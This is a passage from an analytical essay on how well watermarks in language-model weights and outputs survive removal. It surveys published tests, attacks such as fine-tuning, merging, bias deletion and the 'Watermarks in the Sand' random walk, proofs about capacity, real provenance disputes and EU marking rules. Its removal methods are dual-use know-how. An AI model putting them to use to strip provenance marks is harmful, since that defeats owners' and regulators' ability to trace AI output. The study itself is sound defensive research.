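With 100 passages, a figure near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so only large differences are informative. Both marks easily survived quantization and pruning, two of the attacks usually tested. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that these methods try to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes the mark. Fine-tuning on ordinary web text damaged the marks much more, even though it was not intended to remove them. It did not make the text worse, as GaussMark's perplexity was 7.5 before fine-tuning and 7.1 after 2,500 steps.

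*OpenStamp* (2026) compared four text watermarks after 2,500 steps of light fine-tuning on about 60 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the text used to train a large language model from scratch. All four weakened, and OpenStamp's own stayed the easiest to detect. The high cost of training a language model therefore does little to protect a text watermark, because an attacker can fine-tune an existing model instead of training a new one.

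For the result in the table's last row, Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on maths but looked for the watermark in general text. The watermark had weakened considerably more in mathematical text. If a company adapted a stolen model for one trade, the watermark would therefore tend to weaken fastest in the text the company sells.

Merging with the original is a strange attack for a thief, because someone who has the unmarked model may not need the marked one. It makes most sense when the owner has marked an improved version of a model that is already public. Gloaguen and colleagues chose it because it is easy to reproduce and harsher than ordinary use, in which people mostly merge descendants of the marked release. (They also report a perplexity of 10 to 12 for the merged GaussMark models, which is odd. A model that is 90% original should write about as well as the original, as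 it did in their tests of three of the other four marks.)

Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, tested whether merging a marked model with its unmarked original is a good proxy for everyday merging. They fine-tuned marked versions of Llama 3.1 on German, maths and French, then merged them with one another and with their marked parent. In 93% of the settings they compared, merging with the unmarked original harmed the mark more than a chain of merges that kept the same share of the marked model. Merging with the original is therefore a reasonable worst case for everyday merging. It also confirmed GaussMark's weakness, as detection at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from about 89% to 34% when the original made up half of the merged model.

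Much of the loss in detection came from fine-tuning, before any merge. Fine-tuning cut detection of red-green marks from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject used for fine-tuning and to 28–40% on other subjects.

Scharff and colleagues propose a defence that resembles the training of neural image watermarks. At every training step, they temporarily average the model with its unmarked original in random proportions, then adjust the model so that the average would also carry the mark. This raised detection by an average of 25 percentage points, and by up to 51, in tests with one common merging method. It also helped against two merging methods that were not imitated in training. The tests used ordinary users' merging recipes and did not include an attacker trying to defeat this particular defence.

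More training on marked text also helps a mark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues put a red-green mark into two small GPT-2 models, training one on about 40 million tokens and the other on about 9 billion. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, they detected the mark in 47% of passages from the first model and 63% from the second, with a false alarm rate of 1%. After fine-tuning on maths, the figures were 48% and 81%. That much extra training would be expensive for a large model.

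*OpenMarkX* (2025) reports low detection rates for OpenMark, a text mark, even though it outperformed its competitors. After the marked LLaMA-3-8B was merged in equal parts with the original model, the detector found the mark in 28% of passages at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with at most 14% for competing marks. After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on maths, it found the mark in 17%, compared with 8%.

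Whether 17% counts as failure depends on what the owner wants to know. Gloaguen and colleagues want a text mark to identify every passage a model writes, and a mark that misses five passages in six is useless for that. But an owner who suspects a particular company of running a stolen model can collect 100 passages from the company's model. If 17 of them pass the test when only one would be expected to pass without the mark, the evidence is strong. The same reasoning applies to GaussMark's 29% at a 5% threshold. Because GaussMark's guarantee covers one passage at a time, the owner would have to check with unmarked models that false alarms under one key do not cluster.

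### Who has tested what

| Scheme | Result in the designers' own tests | Result under an informed attacker | Who ran the informed or outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditMark | 95–100% of answers kept after edits to the marked layer | 3–40% kept when the attacker knew the question template | Its designers; no outside test |
| GaussMark | Relatively robust to edited text | Untested | Gloaguen and colleagues and Scharff and colleagues, with ordinary changes only |
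| MarkTune | 98% detected, 84% after paraphrasing (Llama 2) | Untested | No outside test |
| OpenMark | 28% detected after a half merge | Untested | No outside test |
| OpenStamp | Easiest of four marks to detect after fine-tuning | Untested | No outside test |
| Merge-resistant training | Up to 51 points better than standard training | Untested | No outside test |
| Subject-specific text mark | Passed every targeted test | 35% of answers still passed | Nasery and colleagues |
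| Seven trigger-set watermarks and two fingerprints | Mostly tested against harmless changes | 0–6% of checks still passed (headline figures) | Nasery and colleagues |

"No outside test" means that none of these three groups included the scheme. Such schemes are untested, so their robustness is unknown. GaussMark is only partly tested, because outsiders have measured how ordinary changes affect it but not how well it withstands deliberate attempts to remove it.

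These results are a poor guide to weight watermarks, even where the mark consists of changed weights. The owner of a model marked with GaussMark has the key and the original model. With a copy of the suspect's weights, the owner could subtract the original matrix and correlate the difference directly with ξ. Merging the marked model with the original shrinks the noise but keeps its pattern. Because the score divides by the length of the difference, merging the two models in equal parts would barely change the score.

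Fine-tuning might not matter much either. The matrix that Gloaguen and colleagues marked has 4,096 × 11,008 entries, about 45 million, so an untouched copy would score about √45,000,000, or 6,700. If fine-tuning moved the matrix 100 times as far as the noise had, in directions unrelated to ξ, the score would still be about 67, though the model's text might show almost no trace of the mark. None of the three outside groups tried to read GaussMark this way, and an attacker who expected it would choose directions related to ξ if they could estimate ξ from the marked weights.

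## What can be proved about removing a watermark

A test shows how a watermark fared against particular attacks, while a theorem can cover every attack of a given kind, including ones nobody has tried. But a theorem applies only if the watermark and the attacker meet its assumptions. Most existing theorems are about images, text or computer programs, so they may not apply to weights.

### A game with two budgets

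*Information-theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding* (O'Sullivan and Moulin, 2003) treats watermarking as a game between an owner who hides a message and an attacker who tries to destroy it. A distortion budget limits how much each may change the object. The hiding capacity is the most data the owner can hide and still read reliably, whatever the attacker does within the attacker's budget.

Cohen and Lapidoth's *The Gaussian Watermarking Game* solves the case where the object is a long list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The owner may change the numbers by an average squared amount of up to D₁, and the attacker may then change them by up to D₂. The owner commits to a method first, and the attacker knows everything about it except the secret key. The attacker can't query the detector, so the theory doesn't cover the query attacks that produced the best results in BOWS.

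If the attacker can only add noise, the capacity in bits per number is

½ log₂(1 + D₁/D₂).

When the two budgets are equal, this is half a bit. An attacker who can use any method within the budget does better by also shrinking the numbers. If A is the average square of the marked numbers, the best attack multiplies each one by 1 − D₂/A and then adds a little noise. This amounts to the best possible lossy compression. The French team in BOWS used a tuned mixture of scaling and noise. The table gives the capacity for numbers with variance 100 and an owner's budget of D₁ = 1.

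| Attacker's budget D₂ | Bits per 1,000 numbers if the attacker only adds noise | Bits per 1,000 numbers under any attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 496 |
| 10 | 69 | 62 |
| 50 | 14 | 7 |
| 121 | 6 | 0 |

At D₂ = 121 the attacker can replace every number with zero, the equivalent of a blank picture. The row for 50 is a small proof of claim 1, that passing a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence about other attacks. A tester who only added noise would conclude that 14 bits survive, but a different attack within the same limit leaves 7.

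The capacities assume a very long list and the best possible code, so real schemes do worse. *One-Shot Information Hiding and Compound Wiretap Channels* (2026) drops the first assumption and recovers the 2003 capacity as a special case.

Normally distributed numbers are also the easiest to mark. Suppose instead that every number is either +10 or −10. An attacker can round each marked number to the nearer value, which erases all small changes. With D₁ = 1, the owner can then send at most 81 bits per 1,000 numbers, compared with 496 above. A similar limit probably applies to a network whose weights are stored at only a few levels.

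Capacity also depends on how the rules state the budget. Cohen and Lapidoth show that the capacity is zero if the attacker only has to stay within D₂ on average over many objects. The attacker can then wipe some objects completely and leave the others alone, so the owner cannot make the risk of an error arbitrarily small. This is a good reason to limit the damage to each object, as BOWS did by setting a minimum quality for each picture.

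In the Gaussian case, the capacity is the same whether or not the owner has the original for comparison, though having it may make the mark simpler to read. With StirMark, having the original helped a lot. These results seem to conflict because the theory, like PSNR, measures damage by squared change, so a barely visible shift of the picture counts as a very destructive attack.

This problem is worse for weights, because reordering a network's neurons produces a large squared change with no loss of performance. A useful theory would have to limit attacks by how much they reduce performance, which these formulas don't do. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* (2026) moves in this direction by treating different signals with the same meaning as equivalent, but leaves calculating the exact capacity to future work.

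### Watermarks in the Sand

The best-known negative result concerns marks in what a model produces. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without significantly lowering quality. A weak watermark only has to resist a specified set of changes, much like a mark designed for a fixed attack suite. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

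- **Quality can be judged.** Given a prompt and a response, the attacker can tell whether the response is as good as the one they started with.
- **Small changes can preserve quality.** The attacker can make random small changes, such as replacing a few words, that have a reasonable chance of leaving the response as good as before. Repeated often enough, these changes must be able to reach any other good response.

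The attacker starts with a marked response, makes a small random change, and keeps the change only if the quality has not fallen below its starting level. Repeating this produces a random walk among good responses. After enough steps, the current response no longer depends on the one the attacker started with, just as the order of a well-shuffled pack of cards doesn't depend on its original order. The changes also don't depend on the owner's secret key, so the detector flags the final response only at its false-alarm rate, the rate at which it flags unmarked responses.

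The attacker doesn't need to know the key or which watermarking scheme was used. If the false-alarm rate is 10%, the basic theorem gives a success rate of about 45%. The rate is this low because the theorem assumes that the random walk works only from responses of at least median quality. If it also works from poorer ones, the success rate approaches 90%, the most that any attacker without the key can expect. The number of attempts grows with the time it takes for the walk's position to stop depending on where it started, and the theorem doesn't give that time for any real model.

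Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three text watermarks, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. A smaller model proposed replacements for short stretches of text, and another model judged the results. For one red-green watermark, the average detection score fell from 6.2 standard deviations above chance to 1.6, just below the usual threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, so some texts were probably still detected as watermarked. The scores for the other two fell from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. GPT-4 slightly preferred the original texts, with average scores of −0.07 to −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, but it compared only texts on which the attack had succeeded.

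The attack doesn't require an unmarked model as good as the marked one, at least for text. The model that proposed the changes couldn't have written good texts by itself. When GPT-4 compared its text with that of Llama 2, the model under attack, it strongly preferred Llama 2's in all 40 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues also weakened two image watermarks, but the model that redrew parts of the pictures was nearly as good as the one under attack.

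This attack tries to preserve quality but not meaning, so an essay may end up making different points as long as it would earn the same grade. The theorem also doesn't rule out weak watermarks. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) shows that a mark built from secret error-correcting codes can survive changes to just under half the bits of a binary message, but no more. This is because an attacker who replaces every bit with a coin toss changes about half of them and leaves no trace of the message.

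### Do the assumptions hold for weights?

Zhang and colleagues treat watermarks in weights as a separate subject, but their argument doesn't depend on the objects being texts or images. If an attacker could take a random walk among all sets of weights that perform well, until the result no longer depended on the starting weights, a weight watermark would disappear for the same reason.

The quality of a small classifier is easy to judge. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, an attacker can measure accuracy to within about a quarter of a percentage point, much finer than the five points that Lukas and colleagues allowed their attackers. For a language model, the attacker has to run a set of evaluations, which takes longer and can miss the loss of a skill they don't test. Still, evaluating a model takes far less compute than training one, so this assumption is at least roughly true.

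Small changes that preserve the model's quality are also easy to find. One step of gentle fine-tuning usually does no harm, and reordering neurons never does. Reordering alone isn't enough to remove the watermark, because an owner with a reference copy can undo the reordering. It is doubtful whether such changes can alter the model enough in a reasonable time.

An untouched copy of the matrix that carries GaussMark would score about 6,700 when compared with the original. To bring this below 5 with changes unrelated to the key, the attacker would have to move the matrix about 1,340 times as far as the mark did. Random steps partly cancel out, so the distance grows only with the square root of their number. If each step were as long as the whole mark, the attacker would need about 1.8 million steps. At one minute per evaluation, that would take more than three years, and it is far from certain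 that the attacker could move that far while keeping the model good at every step.

Blind steps are therefore a poor way to remove a mark from weights, and the theorem gives little reason to expect them to work with little computation. But the theorem doesn't protect the owner, since an attacker who knows the watermarking method doesn't have to take blind steps. Weight shifting removed the mark of Uchida and colleagues with one calculated step and a few epochs of training to repair the model.

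### A mark with a proof of survival

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, offer a positive result. They define removal through a game:

1. The owner draws a secret key, takes the original weights and marks them.
2. The attacker receives the marked weights and returns an altered version.
3. The attacker wins if the detector no longer finds the mark and the quality loss stays below a set limit.

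A mark is unremovable if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of winning.

This watermark changes the biases of a language model's last layer. A bias is a fixed number that the model adds to a token's score before it chooses the next token, so a larger bias makes that token more likely in every context. The owner adds a random number to each bias, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε. The list of these numbers, Δ, is the key. To read the mark from the weights, the owner subtracts the original biases from the suspect ones, multiplies each difference by the matching entry of Δ, and adds up the products. The sum is near zero for an independent model and about ε²n for the marked one, where n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

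The proof assumes that, given what the attacker knows, the original biases are equally likely to lie in any direction from the marked ones, with a spread of ε in each entry. The attacker therefore has to guess which way to move the biases. As with random noise in BOWS, only about 1/√n of the length of a random change lies in the direction that removes the mark. Adding the mark moves the biases by about ε√n, but removing it requires moving them by at least about εn/√(log n), which is nearly 60 times as far for n = 50,000 tokens.

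The theorem measures quality loss by the distance between the attacker's biases and the original ones, which is convenient for a proof but isn't the same as the quality of the text. If an attacker adds the same large number to every bias, the token probabilities don't change, because they depend only on the differences between scores. By the theorem's measure, though, the model is ruined, and the published detector would no longer report the mark because it rejects biases that have moved too far. An owner could easily fix this by subtracting the average change before running the detector. The example shows that a proof, like a list of attacks, can fail to account for changes that preserve the model's function.

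The assumption about what the attacker knows is a bigger problem. The theorem is correct, but this assumption, its main one, is false for prominent open models. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that none of these models has biases in its last layer, so the owner would have to add them. An attacker would then know that the original biases were all zero and could delete the new ones. *OpenMarkX* makes the same objection.

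An owner can also detect the mark in text by adding up the entries of Δ for each distinct token that appears. A second proof covers this method, but only against attackers who change only the biases. Christ and colleagues argue that other attacks could be converted into changes to the biases, but leave the formal proof to later work. Gloaguen and colleagues tested an attack that went beyond the biases, fine-tuning all the weights of a marked Llama 2 on web text. After 500 steps, detection fell from 98% to 24% at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the text got no worse. They looked for the mark only in the text, so their result doesn't contradict the theorem about reading it from the weights.

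Christ and colleagues tested two OPT models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Another language model graded the responses out of 100, and those from the unmarked models averaged about 60. The attacker added random noise to the biases. When the noise was as strong as the mark, the detector still found the mark more than 80% of the time if ε was at least 0.6. When the noise was twice as strong and ε was 1, the detector found the mark at least half the time, but the quality score fell to zero. These results fit the theory, though the theory predicts that random noise is the least effective attack.

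The guarantee for text is also weak at realistic lengths. The chance of missing a mark is at most e^(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of different tokens in the text. With ε = 0.3 and T = 100, that limit is 44%, and most of the responses had fewer than 100 different tokens.

An attacker who can't find the mark could throw away the part of the model that contains it. *OpenStamp* puts its mark in the matrix that produces the token scores. It tested this attack by resetting the whole matrix and training it again. After 800 million tokens, the model's perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 for the marked model. But an attacker doesn't have to reset the matrix, and light fine-tuning had already weakened the mark.

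### Marks on programs

Cryptographers have studied the more general problem of marking a computer program so that nobody can remove the mark without breaking the program. An early negative result concerns indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour and length a scrambled one came from. If a marked program behaves exactly like the original, an attacker can scramble it, and no detector can tell the result from a scrambled copy of the unmarked program.

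This result applies in principle to any weight watermark that leaves a model's outputs exactly the same, but known scrambling methods are far too slow for a large network.

In *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities*, Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues got around the problem by letting the marked program answer differently from the original on a tiny share of inputs. Their result covers certain pseudorandom functions, which turn a secret key and an input into an output that looks random. It holds against attackers who may change the program in any way, a much stronger guarantee than any weight watermark has. *Composability in Watermarking Schemes* (2024) examines when such a mark carries over to a larger program built from the marked part.

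These guarantees don't transfer to neural networks. They depend on pseudorandom functions being designed so that nobody can reconstruct them from examples of their outputs, since anyone who could would have a working copy without the mark. Neural networks lack this protection, because training is a way of reconstructing a function from examples.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) adds a cryptographic signature checker that runs beside the classifier and changes its answer when an input contains a valid signature from the owner. The paper proves that this mark survives any change to the classifier. The proof is short because the checker is separate from the classifier and the theorem assumes that the attacker leaves it alone. A thief with access to the whole model might find the checker and remove it, as with the added biases. The mark also doesn't survive distillation, according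 to the paper.

Another approach is to study how hard it is to decide whether a mark can be removed at all. For trigger-set watermarks, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) defines this as deciding whether there is another network of limited size that gives the same answers as the marked one on all ordinary inputs but a different answer to at least one secret input. The paper places this problem, with a limit on the precision of the weights, in a class called Σ₂ᵖ. Problems in this class involve deciding whether something exists that passes a test on every possible input, and many are thought to be harder than the well-known NP problems.

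The result doesn't show that removal is hard, because it only sets an upper limit on the difficulty, and easy problems are in the class too. The definition of removal also differs from what matters to an owner. It counts a watermark as removed if the answer to a single secret input changes, which an owner with 100 such inputs would hardly notice. It requires the answers on ordinary inputs to stay identical, although a thief would accept slightly worse ones. The paper describes an attacker who makes small changes to the weights as more realistic, but leaves that case open.

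### The limit set by independent training

Christ and colleagues say that no watermark can be unremovable for an attacker who knows enough to train their own model. If the attacker trains an equally good model without using the marked one, its weights have no connection with the owner's key, so a detector with a false-alarm rate of one in a million has only a one-in-a-million chance of flagging it. A detector that flagged such models more often would also flag innocent developers' models more often.

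Any guarantee must therefore assume limits on the attacker's knowledge or resources. Christ and colleagues limit knowledge, by assuming the attacker is uncertain about the original biases. A guarantee based on limited resources would have to show that removing the mark takes nearly as much work as training a new model, so that a thief gains little by stealing the marked one. That would be good enough for most owners, but it would protect small classifiers less than large language models, because small classifiers are easy to retrain.

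Claim 2, that a later attack will remove the mark with little loss of quality, therefore has good theoretical support for generated text and images, where Zhang and colleagues' assumptions are plausible. For weights, the theorems show only that an attacker can always remove the mark by training a new model. No theorem shows that every weight watermark can be removed with less work than that, and none rules out such an attack on a complete network. The theorems provide no evidence about claim 3, that the mark will fail when an owner needs it, because they all assume an attacker who is already trying to remove it.

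## How model weights differ from images as carriers of a mark

Several researchers moved to network watermarks after years of work on images. Mauro Barni ran the first BOWS contest with Piva, and Fernando Pérez-González found its secret key with Comesaña. In 2021, Barni compared the two fields in a survey with Li and Wang and in a shorter paper with Pérez-González and Benedetta Tondi.

### What the specialists carried over

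Li and colleagues keep most of the older vocabulary, including the trade-off between payload, robustness and fidelity. They also describe a coding method taken from image watermarking. In the Uchida mark, each bit depends on whether a secret sum of weights is positive or negative. In the borrowed method, multiples of a fixed step Δ stand for 0 and the points halfway between them stand for 1. Whoever reads the mark takes the bit from the point nearest the sum. The owner never has to move a sum by more than Δ/2 to write the bit.

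The borrowed method fits more bits into the same weights than the Uchida mark. A layer with 576 averaged weights held 1,200 bits without error, and at 2,048 bits 5% were wrong, compared with 28% for the Uchida mark. However, a later shift of little more than Δ/4 can flip a bit. Li and colleagues describe the two methods as similarly robust, but their robustness results for the borrowed method cover only fine-tuning.

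What they consider new is that a network does something. Anyone can read a picture's mark only from the picture, whereas a network's mark may be in its weights or in its response to chosen inputs. Barni, Pérez-González and Tondi (2021), in *DNN Watermarking*, describe the change as marking functions instead of signals, which alters how one measures damage and robustness. They also list bad habits from media watermarking that they hope the new field will avoid. Two years later, in lecture slides titled *GAN fingerprint for active detection/attribution of fake media*, Barni (2023) was still calling for "a brand new theory of function watermarking". (The "fingerprint" in that title is an inserted mark.)

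The slides include a case that combines image and model watermarking. Barni and his co-workers trained an image generator so that every picture it made carried the same 100-bit message. The mark therefore has to survive changes to both the generator and its pictures.

| Change | Bits still correct |
|---|---|
| None | 99.75% |
| Pruning 20% of the generator | 95.87% |
| Pruning 30% of the generator | 67.90% |
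| Rounding the weights to steps of 0.01 | 85.61% |
| Rounding the weights to steps of 0.1 | 49.7% |
| Blurring a picture slightly | 92% |
| Compressing a picture with JPEG at quality 30 | 65% |

A single picture with 65 out of 100 bits correct is three standard deviations above chance, which is weak evidence. But the owner can collect more pictures, and if the errors fell on different bits each time, a majority vote over 25 of them would recover about 94% of the message. Damage to the pictures doesn't affect a mark read from the weights, but the owner has to obtain the weights first.

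Later work has weakened two of the differences in the survey. Li and colleagues thought owners couldn't write a mark directly into finished weights, because the effect on performance would be too hard to predict. GaussMark does this with little harm to the model. Li and colleagues also thought informed detection made no sense for networks, but later schemes use a marked copy or an unmarked original for comparison.

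In their survey, Li and colleagues also judge robustness more harshly than some of their evidence supports. They call most existing marks "very weak" against fine-tuning and overwriting, but their own table shows no wrong bits in the Uchida mark after 20 epochs of fine-tuning on the original data. The description fits overwriting better. Their call for more work on deliberate attacks before anyone relies on these marks to protect property is better supported.

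### What works in the owner's favour

The most useful difference for the forecast is probably who has access to the detector. The most precise attacks in BOWS depended on thousands of queries to a working detector. A company that marks pictures for the public has to offer some way to check them, but the owner of a weight watermark can keep the detector private and use it only when a suspect model turns up. The forecast can therefore exclude attacks that need repeated detector queries.

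Keeping the key secret doesn't stop an attacker from practising. Anyone who knows the method can put their own mark into a similar network, attack it and see whether the mark survives, much as Shamshad's team practised on a public StegaStamp model. Weight shifting and overwriting don't require a detector. The key may also stop being secret after the first lawsuit, since the owner will have to show it to somebody. An owner could prepare by embedding several marks with separate keys and revealing one at a time.

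A reference copy of the original weights also helps, because the owner can use it to undo a reordering of neurons and to read a faint mark much more easily. But it makes the mark less necessary, since comparing a suspect's weights directly with the owner's may show that they were derived from the owner's, even without a watermark. The watermark is still useful if each customer received a different one, because a comparison with the original can show that a model leaked but not who leaked it.

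A model also has more room for a mark than an image does. A BOWS picture has 262,144 pixels, while a fairly small language model has 7 billion weights. Suppose the attacker adds noise whose average square is 100 times that of the mark. By the formula for noise attacks, each pixel or weight can carry about 0.0072 bits, which gives roughly 1,900 bits for the picture and 50 million for the model. An owner who needs only 64 bits could use the rest to repeat them.

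Most designers have used little of this room. The Uchida mark is stored in a few hundred averages from one layer, and weight shifting defeats it by moving those averages, however many other weights the network has. The formula also measures attacks by squared change, which predicts performance poorly. The extra room should improve the forecast for a mark spread too widely for any simple operation to reach all of it, but help little if the mark is in one known place.

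### What works in the attacker's favour, or cuts both ways

Someone who removes a watermark from an image can check for damage by looking at it, but someone who attacks a watermark in a language model has to run tests. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a model that gets 70% right has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a two-point loss could be due to chance, and the loss of an untested skill would go undetected. *Robust and Lossless Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks via Pooled Membership Inference* (2022) calls for designers to preserve a marked network's ability to generalize on its task, and an attacker who wants to keep all of the model's abilities has the same concern.

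A thief who wants the model for one purpose needs to test it only for that purpose. Extra training can also restore a network's lost accuracy, whereas the detail that compression removes from a photograph is gone. The risk of hidden damage may deter some thieves, but an owner can't count on it.

Removing a mark from a picture takes seconds or minutes on one graphics processor. Changing a language model takes more computing time, but that should be weighed against the value of the model the attacker gets. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, about 33,000 times as many as were used in the fine-tuning that weakened the text marks in *OpenStamp*. A thief also has to attack a model only once, and may be willing to spend far more on it than anyone would on a photograph.

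The number of marked objects also matters. Some image marks add nearly the same pattern to every picture, so averaging many marked pictures can reveal it. *Can simple averaging defeat modern watermarks* examines this weakness in twelve methods. Suppose the pictures vary by about 50 brightness levels at each pixel and the pattern has a strength of 1. In an average of 10,000 pictures, the random variation shrinks a hundredfold, to 0.5, while the pattern stays at 1. An attacker can compare this average with an average of unmarked pictures to estimate the pattern, then subtract it. For some methods, including Tree-Ring, the attacker can also forge the mark by adding the pattern to clean pictures.

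An attacker with one leaked model has nothing to average it with, which favours the owner, but a single copy can still reveal a mark. Li and colleagues describe an attack by Wang and Kerschbaum on the Uchida mark. The attack works because embedding pushes the secret sums away from zero. If the key has N columns, a sum of size s requires the squares of the averaged weights to add up to at least about s²/N. Marked weights therefore tend to be more spread out than unmarked ones, and the spread grows with the length of the message. The attacker uses this spread to detect the mark and estimate its length, then overwrites it. A later scheme by Tondi and colleagues removes this clue by matching the marked weights to the distribution of the others.

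The advantage also disappears when an owner gives differently marked copies to several customers. Unlike two photographs, two copies of one model differ only in their marks, so subtracting one from the other gives the exact difference between the marks. Averaging several copies divides the strength of each customer's mark by the number of copies. DeepMarks addresses this with codes designed so that the owner can still identify the customers who made a mixture. A code with parameters v and k serves (v² − v)/(k² − k) customers and identifies groups of up to k − 1. With v = 13 and k = 4, for example, it serves 13 customers and identifies up to three who collude. The codes protect against mixing but not against an attack that destroys the bits.

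Nobody can recall every copy of a released model's weights, or of a published photograph, and mark it again. But a picture agency has its property spread over many files, and it can mark next year's with a better method. A model developer may have most of its property in one file, whose mark is exposed to every attack published afterwards. That file loses value quickly, however, because developers often replace a leading model within a year or two. Copyright in a photograph lasts for decades, so a model's mark doesn't need to hold for nearly as long.

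False claims of ownership are a separate danger, because a mark that survives every attack can still fail to prove who owns the model. A thief can add a second mark to a stolen model and claim to have made it. The real owner can respond by producing an earlier copy that carries only the first mark. The thief can't produce a copy that carries only the second mark without removing the first. Against invented keys, owners can use hashing and registration, and public release dates on model-sharing sites often provide a further record. This difference from images has little effect on whether somebody can remove a mark, but it does affect how useful the mark is to its owner.

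### Disputes over where a model came from

Well-known disputes give some idea of what evidence of copying owners use in practice. In May 2024, three developers released Llama3-V, a model that handles pictures as well as text. Users soon noticed that its code and structure closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from the Chinese company ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University. Llama3-V's weights also ran in MiniCPM's code after someone renamed the parameters.

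The MiniCPM team then tried both models on ancient Chinese characters written on bamboo slips. The team had scanned and labelled the slips for training and hadn't published the data, yet Llama3-V could read them too, and made similar mistakes. Two of the three Llama3-V developers settled the matter with an admission and an apology, and withdrew the model. The slips worked much like a trigger set, but nobody had put them in the training data as a mark, so they were a fingerprint in the sense Furon (2024) uses in lecture slides.

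In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI concluded from a fingerprint of the weights that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The fingerprint measured how widely the attention weights were spread in each layer, and HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim, and the fingerprint didn't settle the dispute. Pangu's defenders replied that the same measure also gives high scores to pairs of models that nobody thinks are related.

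That objection is serious. If the spread of the weights tends to change gradually from the first layer to the last in many models, two independent models can easily show similar curves, and a correlation of 0.927 over a few dozen layers means much less than it would over a few dozen independent numbers. An owner who had drawn a random secret key before releasing the model could calculate the false-alarm rate, whereas anyone using a fingerprint has to estimate it by comparing many unrelated models. A watermark would therefore have had an advantage here, provided it survived later training.

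At least one leaked model carried a watermark, according to its maker. In January 2024, somebody posted a language model called miqu online, and users suspected that it came from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked) version" of an old model. Mensch didn't explain how the watermark worked or say whether it had helped to find the source. Mistral could have traced the leak through a different mark in each customer's copy or through an ordinary investigation.

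No watermark provided the decisive public evidence in any of these cases. This only weakly supports claim 3 (that the mark will fail when its owner needs it), because in two of the cases nobody appears to have inserted a mark. Companies also have good reasons to settle such disputes in private, and an owner whose mark had worked might keep quiet about it to protect the key.

### Marks that film studios rely on

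Cinemas provide the best example of media marks in long use. In 2005, Digital Cinema Initiatives, a joint venture of the big Hollywood studios, published a specification that requires digital cinema equipment to mark films as it plays them. Of the mark's 35 bits, 19 identify the equipment and 16 give the time in 15-minute steps. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 steps, which is more than the 35,136 in a leap year. Every five minutes of film must contain all 35 bits.

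At the lower of the two standard resolutions, five minutes of film contain about 16 billion pixels, or some 455 million for each bit of the mark. A studio that finds a recording made with a hidden camera also has the original film, so it can correct for the angle and the shaking before it reads the mark, and it doesn't offer pirates a detector. The film mark therefore shares three of the advantages of a weight watermark, but it has to survive the same kind of bending and cropping that StirMark simulated.

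In 2004, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences expelled a member after investigators used hidden marks to trace leaked preview tapes to the copies sent to him. Whoever put the films online had not removed the marks, although researchers had spent years publishing ways to remove marks. Outsiders can't work out a success rate, because successes like this become public while studios have little reason to announce that they couldn't read a mark. Still, these cases show that a mark can be useful long after attacks on its general type are widely known.

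### What the EU asks for

European law has recently made marking routine for AI companies, but for a different purpose. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark what their systems generate. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market have until 2 December to comply. Providers can show compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission and the EU's AI Board have since judged the code adequate for showing compliance.

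In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* that Anthropic had signed the code and begun marking Claude's output worldwide. In October, Bonk (2026) reported in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* that OpenAI would also mark text and code generated in the EU.

Such a rule is awkward to apply to open-weight models, because if a separate program adds the mark to each answer, anyone who downloads the model can leave that program out. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the first draft of the code, from December 2025, therefore suggested that providers of these models encode a mark in the weights during training, so that companies building on the model could comply more easily. The final code's main commitments apply to AI systems. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that separate model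 providers may join voluntarily and that the code encourages them to mark at the model level.

A mark placed in the weights to show that a machine made something is still a text or image mark. It has to work on a single passage or picture, with few false positives, and outsiders need to be able to use its detector. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) lists public detection among the code's four core commitments for providers. An owner trying to prove a model's origin, by contrast, can keep the detector private and collect as much output as needed. Marks that follow the code therefore give up one of the main advantages that weight watermarks have over image watermarks, and their removal by attackers would be weak evidence about marks read privately from weights.

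Garina notes that there are no widely accepted benchmarks for these marks yet, so providers under the code will at first rely on their own tests. Each developer can then choose the attacks that its mark has to survive, as has happened in both fields, for example with NeuralMark and *ComMark*.

### How far a likeness can be trusted

The published record probably makes watermarks look easier to remove than they are, because researchers can publish a successful attack on a known scheme but usually have nothing to submit when an attack fails. Suppose 50 of 100 attacks succeed, and researchers publish 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures. Readers would see 40 successes and 10 failures, and might conclude that attacks work 80% of the time.

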